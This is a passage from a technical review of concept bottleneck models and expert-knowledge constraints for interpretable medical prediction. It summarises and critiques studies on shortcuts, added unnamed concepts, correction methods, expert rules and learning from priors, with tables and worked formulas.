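This failure is likely in practice. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care, using age and the 15 variables of a standard severity score as known concepts. They treated variables that correlated strongly with these concepts as shortcuts, and blanked them out in the test data. The residual version struggled to beat the simpler models. When they set the cut-off for a strong correlation at 0.8, 57 per cent of the remaining variables had a correlation of at least 0.1 with at least one shortcut. The researchers recommend the EYE version.

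That version is safe only if the shortcut adds no predictive information beyond the concepts. Otherwise, the shortcut improves accuracy on held-out data from the same hospital, and λ is chosen to preserve that accuracy. Hong and colleagues have since analysed when penalties of this kind fail.

### Birds with and without the shortcut

The proofs cover only linear models, so Wang, Jabbour and colleagues tested deep networks on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. They created a shortcut by adding random noise to each photograph at one of ten levels, chosen according to the species that a concept-based model predicted. The noise therefore revealed only what the concepts already revealed about the species. They trained models on these photographs, then tested each model on photographs with the same noise and on clean ones.

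| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 75.7 | 55.8 |
| Strict bottleneck | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Concepts plus end-to-end features, no penalty | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| Known concepts first, then residual | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| EYE penalty | 76.0 | 75.2 |

The end-to-end model lost 20 percentage points of accuracy when the noise disappeared. The strict bottleneck lost no accuracy on clean photographs, but it was about four points less accurate than the end-to-end model on noisy ones. Both new models matched the end-to-end model on noisy photographs and stayed just as accurate on clean ones. The model in the third row, which receives both the concepts and the photograph but has no penalty, still relied partly on the noise.

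On clean photographs, the new models beat the strict bottleneck by about two to three points. This difference is larger than sampling error would explain, but much smaller than the difference between any concept-based model and the end-to-end one. The concepts provided most of the protection, and the additions recovered a little accuracy.

The researchers had also designed the noise to satisfy their own assumptions, so they tested cases where those assumptions fail. When they tied the noise directly to the species, so that it held information beyond the concepts, the residual version did worse than the end-to-end model on noisy photographs and on some of the clean tests, but the EYE version still beat the end-to-end model on clean photographs. When they replaced some of the concepts with random numbers, both versions stayed ahead of the other models on clean photographs until no real concept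 was left, which suggests that an expert's list can contain many useless concepts and still help.

### Chest x-rays and concepts without names

The medical test used over 100,000 chest x-rays to predict pulmonary oedema, or excess fluid in the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues dropped x-rays from the training data until being male had a correlation of 0.65 with oedema, then tested the models on data in which the correlation ranged from −1 to 1. Every model got much worse as the correlation reversed, but the EYE version did best across the range. When the researchers made the training correlation stronger still, the EYE version did worse than the strict bottleneck on test data that differed greatly from the training data, because its freedom to look beyond the concepts left it less protected.

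The known concepts in this experiment were the 2,048 numbers in the last layer of another network, which the researchers had trained to detect enlarged hearts. Their medical reasoning was sound, because people with heart trouble are more likely to develop heart failure, which can fill the lungs with fluid. But unlike ordinary concepts, these numbers have no labels, and a doctor could not read or correct any of them. The experts contributed only the choice of a related disease. The results are evidence that this kind of knowledge can protect a model from a shortcut, but they don't show whether a doctor could follow the model's reasoning.

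The features that the network adds have no names in any of these experiments. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues say that experts would have to examine them before anyone relied on the model, because some shortcuts carry information beyond the concepts. This could be hard, because on both the birds and the x-rays, heat maps looked much the same for models that depended on the shortcut as for models that didn't.

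### What other designs add, and what stays readable

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, instead put the missing information in the bottleneck itself. They added 144 concepts that the network learned without labels to the 112 labelled bird concepts, and forced about half of the added ones to zero on any given photograph. The share of misidentified birds fell from 0.199 to 0.177, close to the 0.175 that Koh and colleagues had reported for their end-to-end model. With only 16 added concepts, it fell to 0.183.

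The labelled concepts in this design stay as readable as before, and the network predicted them slightly better. The invented concepts are harder to interpret. In a second experiment, on scenes filmed from cars, Sawada and Nakamura looked at which parts of the picture these concepts responded to, and found that a single one could cover traffic signs, signals and the cars ahead. When they kept the bottleneck at 112 bird concepts and replaced labelled ones with invented ones, the error hardly changed. A version with no labelled concepts had an error of 0.191, lower than the strict bottleneck's. This is welcome where labels are scarce, but it also means that the model can identify birds quite well without the concepts that people can read.

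*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2022) keeps the experts' list of concepts unchanged but represents each concept with many numbers instead of the single number used in a strict bottleneck. The numbers for "bone spur" can record the spur's size and position, or something else. The network computes one set of numbers for the concept being present and another for its being absent, then mixes the two according to the concept's estimated probability. A doctor corrects a concept by making the network use only one of the two sets. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report that these models match or beat ordinary networks and that corrections improve them more than they improve standard bottlenecks.

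However, the doctor sees only a probability for each concept, not the other information that the concept's numbers contain. With Sawada and Nakamura's design, she can at least tell which parts of the bottleneck have no meaning yet. Here, the extra information is included under the name of a concept she thinks she understands. The design deliberately allows this leakage, although Espinosa Zarlenga has since argued that some leakage is harmless.

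In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) describe the design that makes the network's additions easiest to separate from the concepts. They turn a trained network into a bottleneck by computing concept scores from its internal features and predicting the outcome from those scores with a simple linear model. If the result is less accurate than the original network, they freeze it and fit a second linear model to its errors, using the network's own features. This closely resembles the residual version of the concept credible model. The final prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs, so anyone can remove the second model and measure how accurate the concepts are alone.

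Adding the two parts together has a drawback when a doctor makes a correction. The correction moves the first part by the same amount whether or not the second part exists, and the second part doesn't change. Laguna and colleagues tried this hybrid on datasets where the plain version had responded poorly to corrections. The hybrid was slightly more accurate than the plain version, but corrections didn't help it any more.

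One way to control the unnamed part is to make it very small. In *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions*, Li, Mamouei and colleagues (2022) used the health records of 1,975,630 UK patients to predict heart failure within five years. The only concepts they named were atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), high blood pressure and diabetes. Those alone are not enough to predict heart failure well, so the network added a code of six yes-or-no digits. It used 22 of the 64 possible combinations, in effect sorting the patients into 22 groups. The AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for an end-to-end network. In a second task, on patients with coronary heart disease, it was 0.87, compared with 0.90.

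A doctor can then ask how the predicted risk would change for patients in one group if they also had high blood pressure. For one group with atrial fibrillation and diabetes, it rose by 20 per cent. Li and colleagues sensibly allow such questions only where the group contains enough patients both with and without the added condition. As with any edit to a concept, the answer describes the model's predictions rather than the effect of a treatment. The researchers concede that it is hard to explain why the network grouped patients as it did, though they suggest comparing the patients' characteristics in each group. A person could do this for 22 groups, but not for 2,048 unnamed features.

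### Extra concepts for medical images

Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, tested invented concepts on four kinds of medical image. Their network has a separate small module for each concept, so that a faint sign does not have to share features with an obvious one. Each module compares what it extracts from the image with lists of numbers that represent the concepts' names, which a language model trained on clinical text produces. An invented concept has no name, so the network learns a list of numbers for it instead. A penalty keeps these learned lists different from each other and from those of the named concepts.

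The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses. The model in the third column has the new modules but no invented concepts, and the one in the fourth also has two or three invented concepts.

| Images | Strict bottleneck | New model, named concepts only | New model with invented concepts | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 827 moles and melanomas | 85.9 | 85.9 | 88.2 | 86.5 |
| 3,230 images of skin conditions | 78.4 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
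| 254 breast ultrasounds | 77.2 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 77.6 |
| 2,635 lung nodules | 83.6 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 84.1 |

Wang, Hou and Chen conclude that their model beats both the strict bottleneck and the end-to-end network because the invented concepts supply additional information. The figures support this only weakly. The strict bottleneck was never more than a point behind the end-to-end network, so it had little accuracy to recover. Invented concepts raised accuracy by 2.3 points on moles and melanomas and by 1.7 on lung nodules, but by less than a point on skin conditions, and they lowered it on breast ultrasounds. Results for a single model typically varied by one to several points depending on how the researchers split the data. Accuracy on lung nodules also dropped to 75.3 per cent when the model had one invented concept instead of two, which is difficult to explain.

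The separate modules look like the more solid improvement. For the skin conditions, the AUC for recognising the named concepts was 62 per cent in the strict bottleneck and 81 per cent in the new model before it had any invented concepts.

The invented concepts appear in the model's explanations as "C1" and "C2", and the researchers left putting them into words to later work. In the published version, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead have the network draw its additional concepts from a bank compiled from medical literature, and they report that the new method outperforms earlier ones. This should make the additions much easier to read, but the network can no longer add a concept that nobody has written down. Such a bank could still have supplied the saber sheath trachea, which was in the literature.

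### Keeping corrections effective

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much accuracy is lost when the list of concepts is incomplete. The researchers took two collections of photographs whose concepts are enough to identify every species, then removed most of the concepts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

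| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Mammals, 85 concepts | Mammals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Marcou and colleagues' residual model | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| End-to-end | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |

With the full lists, all four models performed about equally well. With the short lists, the models that could add information lost little, but the strict bottleneck fell behind the residual model by about 20 points on the birds and almost 24 points on the mammals.

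Missing concepts are only part of the explanation. Marcou and colleagues also predicted the species from the true values of the remaining concepts. This gave 76.2 per cent accuracy with the nine mammal concepts, so a model that reaches 91.8 must be using something else in the photograph. With the 22 bird concepts it gave 84.9 per cent, far above the strict bottleneck's 47.9, so most of the bottleneck's errors on birds came from mispredicting the concepts it still had. An unnamed channel can usefully compensate for these errors too, so a gain in accuracy does not prove that the network has found a sign the experts missed.

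The model was mainly an attempt to solve the problem with corrections. Suppose a radiologist tells a network that a supposed bone spur is an artefact. The named concept changes, but the unnamed numbers came from the same image and may still reflect the spur. Marcou and colleagues therefore have the network estimate how the named and unnamed numbers vary together, and it uses this to update the unnamed ones after a correction. For one concept and one unnamed number r, the rule is:

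new r = old r + (covariance of r and the concept ÷ variance of the concept) × change in the concept

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, lowering the concept's score by 2 lowers r by 1. If r is unrelated to the concept, the covariance is zero and r doesn't change.

They also added a term to the training that penalises wrong answers after someone has corrected every concept. Without it, correcting the concepts improved the bird predictions when the network had 20 unnamed numbers, but left accuracy almost unchanged when it had 500, because the network had learned to rely on those numbers instead. With the term, corrections improved predictions at both sizes, and the standard model identified more than 90 per cent of the birds when all 22 concepts were corrected.

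Corrections can thus remain useful in a model that adds to the experts' list, provided its developers train it to use them. The method is not yet ready for clinical use. The corrections came from stored labels, the subjects were birds and wild or domestic mammals, and the 20 unnamed numbers remain unexplained. Marcou and colleagues suggest that the estimated covariances might help reveal what each number encodes, but they have not yet tried this.

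## The case for using expert knowledge to constrain training

Doctors know many things about a disease that they can't write down as labels on individual patients. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them sooner and more aggressively, so using the model to decide whom to send home could have been disastrous. A doctor who can't say exactly how much asthma added to one patient's risk can still say that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

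Some researchers use general statements like this to limit what a network can learn. One way is to add a penalty to the training error whenever the network departs from the expert's statement. The EYE penalty, for example, does this for weight on features outside the experts' list. Strong evidence in the data can still outweigh a penalty. Another way is to build the network so that it can't depart from the statement, even if the data contain strong evidence against it.

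### Matching a pathologist's priorities

A concept bottleneck can predict every concept well and still base its answer on the wrong ones. Pathologists recognise an eosinophil, a type of white blood cell, by its red granules, and its shape hardly matters to them. A network trained on images from one laboratory may give the granules and the shape equal weight.

*Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a penalty for this. To measure how much the model relies on concept l when it predicts cell type k, a program sets that concept to zero, recomputes the prediction and records the change in probability:

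Δ_kl = |p_k − p_k without concept l|

The penalty then depends on whether the pathologist rated the concept high, mid or low:

penalty = Σ_high (1 − Δ_kl) + Σ_low Δ_kl

Concepts rated mid add nothing to the penalty. Training minimises the usual errors for concepts and outcome plus λ times the penalty. Suppose the model gives a cell a 0.9 probability of being an eosinophil. If removing granule colour, which is rated important, lowers that to 0.3, Δ is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4. If removing cell shape, which is rated unimportant, lowers it to 0.8, Δ is 0.1 and so is the penalty. The penalty for an important concept is zero only when removing it moves the probability from 1 to 0. If a model met this target for several concepts, the probability of its answer would fall to 0 whenever one of them was missing, which is a reason to keep λ small.

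The researchers trained models on one collection of blood cell images and tested them on two others, made with different stains and microscopes. They also trained a version with random importance ratings, to check whether any interference with the concepts would help. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, which combine the share of each cell type that a model finds with the share of its identifications that are right.

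| Importance ratings | 2,019 unseen images | 4,339 unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| Random | 67.4 | 52.7 |
| Pathologist's | 70.5 | 58.4 |

The pathologist's ratings added about four points on both collections of unseen images, and random ratings added little or nothing. The margins of error were mostly three to six points, so neither gain is conclusive by itself, but the pathologist's ratings improved scores on unseen images with every network design the researchers tried. On the original collection, all the models already scored above 99.

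They repeated the experiment on photographs of benign and malignant skin conditions, taking the ratings from a published discussion instead of a clinician. Scores on 656 unseen images rose by one to four points, but the best model reached only 60.

### Rules that exclude combinations

An expert may also know that certain findings together settle the diagnosis. In *FI-CBL*, Utkin, Konstantinov and Kirpichenko (2024) give the example rule that a lung nodule is malignant if it has a spiculated (spiky) edge and contains necrosis (dead tissue). In *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, Konstantinov and Utkin (2024) show how to build such a rule into a network's last layer so that no prediction can break it.

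The network first gives a probability to every combination of findings and diagnosis. The last layer sets the forbidden combinations to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

new π_j = u_j π_j / Σ_k u_k π_k

Here π_j is the network's probability for combination j, and u_j is 1 if the rules allow that combination and 0 if they don't. Suppose the network produces the probabilities in the "before" columns for one nodule.

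| Spiculated | Necrosis | Malignant, before | Benign, before | Malignant, after | Benign, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| no | yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| no | no | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

The rule forbids a benign nodule with both findings, which removes 0.20 of the probability. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.80, so that they sum to 1, raises the probability of malignancy from 0.50 to 0.625. It also lowers the probability of spiculation from 0.70 to 0.625 and that of necrosis from 0.60 to 0.50. All three change because a conflict with the rule could mean either that the nodule is malignant or that the network has misread one of the findings. If a radiologist then confirms both findings, the probability of malignancy becomes 1. Without the rule, it would be 0.30/0.50, or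 0.6.

The drawback is the number of combinations. Ten yes-or-no signs and a yes-or-no diagnosis make 2,048, and each further sign doubles that. Konstantinov and Utkin therefore also offer a cheaper version, which turns each rule into an inequality between separate probabilities. For the nodule it is:

P(malignant) + P(not spiculated) + P(no necrosis) ≥ 1

If the network assigns each finding a probability of 0.9, the probability of malignancy must be at least 0.8. But the inequality is weaker than the full calculation. The "before" probabilities in the table add up to 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.2, so they already satisfy it.

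Rules can replace some missing labels. Konstantinov and Utkin tested a rule on 5,000 handwritten digits, each coloured white or blue, with an outcome that depended on the colour and on whether the digit was odd. The rule helped when few digits had labels and made almost no difference once half of them did.

Utkin and colleagues apply rules in a simpler method, which cuts each image into patches, groups similar patches, and counts how often each group appears in images with a given concept. When they deliberately reversed some of the labels in a digit image set, accuracy fell much more slowly with a correct rule than without one. Neither paper reports a test on patients, so the case for using these rules in medicine is based on their logic.

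### From disease to finding

A concept bottleneck usually predicts disease from findings, but diseases cause findings. Pneumonia produces opacities (pale patches) on a chest x-ray. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) describes a model that follows the causal direction. A radiologist filled in a table of 11 findings and six labels (five conditions and "no relevant finding"), marking each pair as strongly linked, weakly linked or not linked. The radiologist linked only 21 of the 66 pairs. Training adjusts the strength of those links and keeps all the others at zero.

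The model computes the probability of each finding with a formula called a noisy-OR:

P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − b_k) × Π_j (1 − s_jk)

The product runs over the patient's diseases. The number s_jk is the strength of the link from disease j to finding k, and b_k is the chance of seeing the finding without any of these diseases. If b_k is 0.05 for opacities, and the link strengths are 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.3 for heart failure, a patient with pneumonia alone has opacities with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.62. For a patient with both diseases, the probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.73.

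The model uses Bayes' rule to work back from findings to a diagnosis. If 20 per cent of patients have pneumonia and no other disease is being considered, seeing opacities raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.2 × 0.62 / (0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 76 per cent. If the patient is known to have heart failure, which could also explain the opacities, the same calculation gives only 35 per cent. A doctor would make the same adjustment, unlike a model that simply adds up points for each finding. QMR-DT, a diagnostic program from 1990, used this formula but could not read images, whereas Rafferty and colleagues use a neural network to detect the findings.

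The model was trained and tested on 40,083 chest x-rays from one American database, and had an average AUC of 0.797. A version that learned all 66 links from the data scored 0.763, a decision tree using the same predicted findings scored 0.736, and an end-to-end network scored 0.683. Without the radiologist's table, the model also learned some absurd links. The strongest linked pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) to an unremarkable x-ray, perhaps because a report can call the heart unremarkable when the lung is not.

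The comparison with the learned version is the fairest, since the two models differ only in what the radiologist supplied. But her table also gave her model better starting values, and 66 numbers should not be hard to estimate from roughly 32,000 training images, so some of the gain may come from the starting values rather than the forbidden links. The test was also easy, because Rafferty and colleagues extracted both the findings and the diseases from the same written reports, using lists of phrases drawn up by radiologists, and did not test the model on x-rays from another hospital.

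### Direction and shape

The statement about asthma constrains the direction of an effect, and a network satisfies it if changing "no asthma" to "asthma" never lowers the predicted risk, whatever the patient's other characteristics. This kind of constraint has some of the oldest medical support, in studies from the early 2000s that *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* cites.

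Sometimes an expert knows more than the direction, for example that a risk rises quickly at first and then levels off. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use this kind of knowledge. The partial dependence of a prediction on age, say, is the average prediction when everyone in the data has the same age and keeps their other characteristics:

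PD(v) = (1/N) Σ_i f(v, other features of case i)

Calculating this for each age v gives a curve. The expert supplies the general form of the curve, such as h(v) = a ln(v) + b, and training finds a and b along with the network's weights. It minimises:

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × average of (PD(v) − h(v))²

The programmer can choose the values of v at which to apply the penalty, including values that no training case has. For example, concrete gains strength roughly with the logarithm of its age, and Claes and colleagues trained networks on samples up to 15 days old, then tested them on older ones. When they applied the penalty at evenly spaced ages across the whole range, the networks were nearly as accurate as networks whose training data included older concrete. The networks did little better than unconstrained ones, and sometimes worse, when the penalty covered only the ages in the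 training data.

The method could be useful for patients whose age group has few training records, but Claes and colleagues used no medical data. They tested it on data about concrete and the acidity of inland water, and on several artificial problems. On one of the artificial problems, constrained networks trained on 50 cases did at least as well as an unconstrained network trained on 300.

Constraining only a network's average curve could also fail in medicine. Suppose a higher dose of a drug raises the risk by ten percentage points in half the patients and lowers it by ten in the other half. The average curve of risk against dose is flat, so a network could match an expert's flat curve perfectly while getting the effect backwards in every patient. A constraint on direction is safer in this respect because it applies to each patient separately. Claes and colleagues suggest constraining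 the curves of individual cases but have not tried it.

### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

All these methods depend on getting reliable statements from experts. The best study of how to get them is by Gennatas and colleagues, although their model is not a neural network. They predicted deaths in hospital from the records of 24,508 intensive care patients, with 17 variables each. An algorithm called RuleFit built many small decision trees, turned each path through a tree into a rule, and kept the 126 rules that predicted best. Each rule picks out a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and a low coma score.

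Fifteen clinicians then rated each group's risk of death relative to the average patient on a five-point scale, without seeing the actual death rate. This took them 41 minutes on average, far less than labelling thousands of patients would have. The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and by the actual death rates, then looked closely at the rules whose two ranks differed most.

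The clinicians had expected more deaths among some patients with very low coma scores, which normally indicate deep unconsciousness. But the database gave the lowest possible score to patients on a breathing tube, because staff could not assess their responses. Among patients with low scores, 28 per cent of those without a tube died, compared with 19 per cent of those with one. Papers using this popular database had largely ignored the problem.

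A second error involved oxygen levels. Clinicians thought patients with good levels were at low risk, but in the data their risk appeared higher. The measurement was missing for 54 per cent of patients, nearly all of them without a breathing tube, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. A value just above the average therefore often meant that the patient had a tube. Among patients with good oxygen levels, 13 per cent of those with a tube died, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the others. The algorithm had in effect used the oxygen value to identify patients with a tube, which the data did not record.

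In other cases the clinicians were probably wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients in otherwise good condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but either side could be wrong.

The final model treats every disagreement as a fault in the rule. The researchers either dropped the most disputed rules or penalised them in proportion to the disagreement. Dropping rules made predictions worse on patients from the same records, but better on a recoded version of the records and on patients from later years. In those two tests, about 400 training patients were enough to reach the best accuracy, instead of 800. Accuracy fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 least disputed rules.

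A later study found a much smaller benefit. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) asked 25 clinicians to rate 46 rules about when children could come off a ventilator. At a second hospital, the clinicians' ratings raised the AUC from 0.791 to 0.799, a gain the researchers consider unlikely to matter in practice. They suggest that the two hospitals' patients may have been too similar for expert knowledge to make much difference.

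### Constrained but still unreadable

A network can satisfy a constraint without becoming any easier to understand. Claes and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers, and matching a curve for age does not show how those layers combine age with the other inputs. Rules have the same limitation. Utkin and colleagues describe neural concept models, including the bottleneck, as black boxes and present their own counting method as the transparent alternative. In the nodule example, a doctor who sees the probability of necrosis fall from 0.60 to 0.50 can't tell from that number whether the image or the rule caused the change. A network can even satisfy a rule using concepts that don't match their names.

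The exceptions are models that apply the constraint to a part people can already read. Rafferty and colleagues' model has 21 links, each between a disease and a finding, and a radiologist could check all their strengths in a few minutes. The pathologist's ratings likewise change a model that already has named concepts. Constraints are therefore better seen as an addition to readable models than as a replacement for them.

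### When the expert is wrong

The other objection is that a wrong rule constrains a network as firmly as a right one. Utkin and colleagues illustrate their method with ten invented nodules, six malignant and four benign, and the rule that a nodule with a grainy edge is malignant. Two of the benign nodules have grainy edges. If their diagnoses are correct, these two are evidence that the rule is wrong, but the method excludes them, which raises the share of malignant nodules from 6 in 10 to 6 in 8, or 0.75. (The paper gives 0.818, but its calculation counts the original share twice.)

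One remedy is to let the expert say how sure she is of a rule. Utkin and colleagues allow a rule to hold with probability q. Cases that obey the rule then get weight q, and cases that break it get weight 1 − q. With q = 0.8, the share of malignant nodules becomes 4.8 / 6.8, or about 0.71. With q = 0.5, the rule has no effect.

Claes and colleagues tested the effect of an expert getting the shape of the curve wrong. They replaced the logarithm for concrete with a square root, which keeps rising more steeply at high ages. The constraint no longer helped at ages that the training data covered, but on older concrete it still helped almost as much as the correct curve did. This result is reassuring about small errors but provides little evidence about large ones, because a square root, like a logarithm, rises and gradually flattens.

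Asking several experts helps only if they make different mistakes. Digitale and colleagues gave more weight to the clinicians' ratings where they agreed, but note that this does not protect against a shared bias. The most disputed of their rules described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The clinicians ranked these children among the most likely to come off it soon, but none in the training data did. The researchers suspect that the clinicians misread the question, taking 12 hours as a sign that a child was already well enough to try coming off. However, 40 per cent of such children at the second hospital did come off the ventilator successfully, so the clinicians may have been less wrong than they appeared from the training data.

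Developers can't settle such cases by trying several values of λ and keeping the one that predicts best on patients from the same source as the training patients. Gennatas and colleagues explain that, with enough of these validation patients, this procedure will set λ to zero. It rejects good advice along with bad, because shortcuts still work on those patients. To find out whether a constraint is worth keeping, developers need patients from a second hospital, and they need a third hospital to measure how well the chosen model performs. Digitale and colleagues had only two hospitals, so they could not choose among the seven versions of their model and reported results for all of them.

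## The case for concepts without an expert label on every case

WBCatt, a collection of white blood cell images, has 10,198 images and 29 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the nucleus has two lobes. Labelling every concept on every image takes 295,742 entries, while a table of how often each concept occurs in each of the five cell types takes 145. Few hospitals can pay specialists to label images this thoroughly for every disease they want a model to recognise, but much of the same knowledge is available more cheaply. Specialists can estimate frequencies from experience, radiologists already describe what they see in their reports, and language models have been trained on a great deal of medical text.

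These sources are less exact than an expert's label on each image. The methods that use them range from needing many hours of a radiologist's time to needing none.

### Detailed markings on 30 mammograms

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify the margins, or edges, of breast masses as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated, and to predict cancer from the margin scores alone. Their first version classified margins accurately but relied on parts of the mammogram unrelated to the margin. More images might have helped, but they had only 1,136, from 484 patients, so a radiologist traced the margin and circled its most informative features on 30 of them.

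The network stores prototypes, which are small patches of training images that typify one kind of margin. It divides a new image into a 14 × 14 grid and scores how closely each patch resembles each prototype:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here d is the squared distance between the network's descriptions of the patch and the prototype, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A patch with d = 0.1 scores about 2.4, and one with d = 1 scores about 0.7. The network averages the nine highest scores for each prototype and uses these averages to choose the margin type. On the 30 detailed images, training penalises a prototype for resembling anything outside the area the radiologist marked. On the other images, where radiologists drew only a box around the mass, the penalty applies outside the box.

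The final model classified 83 per cent of 78 test images correctly, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Barnett and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary network. But a radiologist had labelled the margin type of every mass. The 30 markings only removed the need to mark the relevant area on every image, and they worked only in part. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), which describes a successor to the model, reports that the earlier model's prototypes often covered more than the margin, or even the entire lesion, so users had to analyse the margin themselves.

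### Concept labels on a few cases

In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Hu, Huang and colleagues trained models using an outcome label for every image but concept labels for only a small share of the images.

For each remaining image, a program finds the labelled images that look most similar and averages their concept labels. It weights each label by 1 divided by that image's distance, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if the three nearest images are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the first two show a sign and the third doesn't, the estimated label is 0.75.

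A network trained only on these borrowed labels may learn to predict a sign from an irrelevant part of the image. Hu and colleagues therefore make a second estimate. They compare the network's representation of the concept with each region of the image, average the similarities and apply a threshold. Training penalises disagreement between the two estimates.

The method was tested on birds, mammals and two medical datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the medical datasets. The last row is for a concept embedding model trained with every label.

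| Images with concept labels | Blood cells: concepts | Blood cells: cell type | Skin lesions: concepts | Skin lesions: diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per class | 91.5 | 99.1 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 5% | 93.5 | 99.6 | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| 10% | 94.0 | 99.7 | 73.7 | 70.1 |
| 15% | 94.4 | 99.7 | 73.9 | 72.6 |
| 20% | 94.4 | 99.7 | 76.5 | 74.6 |
| All | 95.3 | 99.7 | 77.2 | 75.9 |

For blood cells, concept labels on five images, one for each cell type, were almost enough. Cells of one type look much alike, so one example probably reveals a lot about the others. Skin lesions with the same diagnosis vary more. With 10 per cent of the labels, the model lost almost six points of diagnostic accuracy, more than the average loss of about four points that Hu and colleagues report across all four collections. With 20 per cent, or 17 images per diagnosis, the loss was just over one point, and that still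 means labelling only about 85 images instead of more than 400.

### Frequencies instead of labels

The Prior-guided Concept Predictor, by Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, is trained using the diagnosis for each image and a prior P(c_m | y) for every disease y and concept m. The prior is the share of patients with disease y who have concept m. The method needs no concept labels on individual images.

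Suppose the training image shows a melanoma. An image-recognition network first produces one raw score per concept, and we can call this list z. The program then invents a set of concept labels, c̃, by tossing a weighted coin for each sign. An atypical pigment network, whose prior in melanoma is 0.97, gets a 1 in 97 of every 100 tosses on average. The program multiplies the scores by these invented labels and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

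γ = softmax(z × c̃)

It uses the weights to strengthen the scores of signs that are both visible in the image and expected in the disease:

z′ = z × (1 + βγ)

The number β controls the size of this adjustment. No score drops to zero, so the network can still learn from a faint sign. A final layer turns z′ into a probability for each concept. After training, the model predicts concepts from the image alone.

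The training error has four parts. The first pulls the scores of images with the same disease together and pushes those of different diseases apart. The second compares the predicted concepts with each disease's priors and rewards a higher score for the true diagnosis. To score a disease, it multiplies each concept's predicted probability by its prior for that disease and adds up the products. Suppose that one concept, an atypical network, occurs in 97 per cent of melanomas and 20 per cent of moles, and another occurs in 10 per cent of melanomas and 80 per cent of moles. An image with predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.89 for melanoma and 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.34 for a mole.

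The third part compares the average prediction for each disease with its prior, using a measure called KL divergence. If the network finds an atypical pigment network in only half of melanomas, the penalty is:

0.97 × log(0.97 / 0.5) + 0.03 × log(0.03 / 0.5) ≈ 0.56

This part falls to zero when the average matches the prior, and it matters most in practice. Without it, the model predicted an atypical pigment network in essentially no melanomas, and with it the average was 0.97. The fourth part pushes the weights γ to concentrate on a few concepts.

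The table compares this method with training on expert labels, using F1 scores in per cent.

| What the score measures | Blood cells, expert labels | Blood cells, priors only | Skin lesions, expert labels | Skin lesions, priors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 88.8 | 79.0 | 75.4 | 69.0 |
| Outcome, strict bottleneck | 96.1 | 95.2 | 77.1 | 45.2 |
| Outcome, one concept at a time | 96.3 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 87.5 |

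The strict bottleneck performed very poorly on skin lesions because it uses every predicted concept, and two important signs of melanoma were among the worst predicted. The F1 score was 61 for an atypical pigment network and 48 for irregular dots and globules. The model in the last row selects the most informative concepts one at a time and can avoid signs that it predicts badly. It did almost as well with priors as with expert labels. An end-to-end network scored 95.0 on the same lesions. All the skin results are uncertain because there were only 200 images in total.

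A more basic weakness is that a prior doesn't specify which patients have a sign. A network could do well on all four parts of the training error by identifying melanoma first and then outputting its usual signs, whether or not the patient has them. A doctor reading those signs would take them as independent support for the diagnosis, even though the network had derived them from it. The concept scores for blood cells can't rule this out, because a cell's type largely determines its features.

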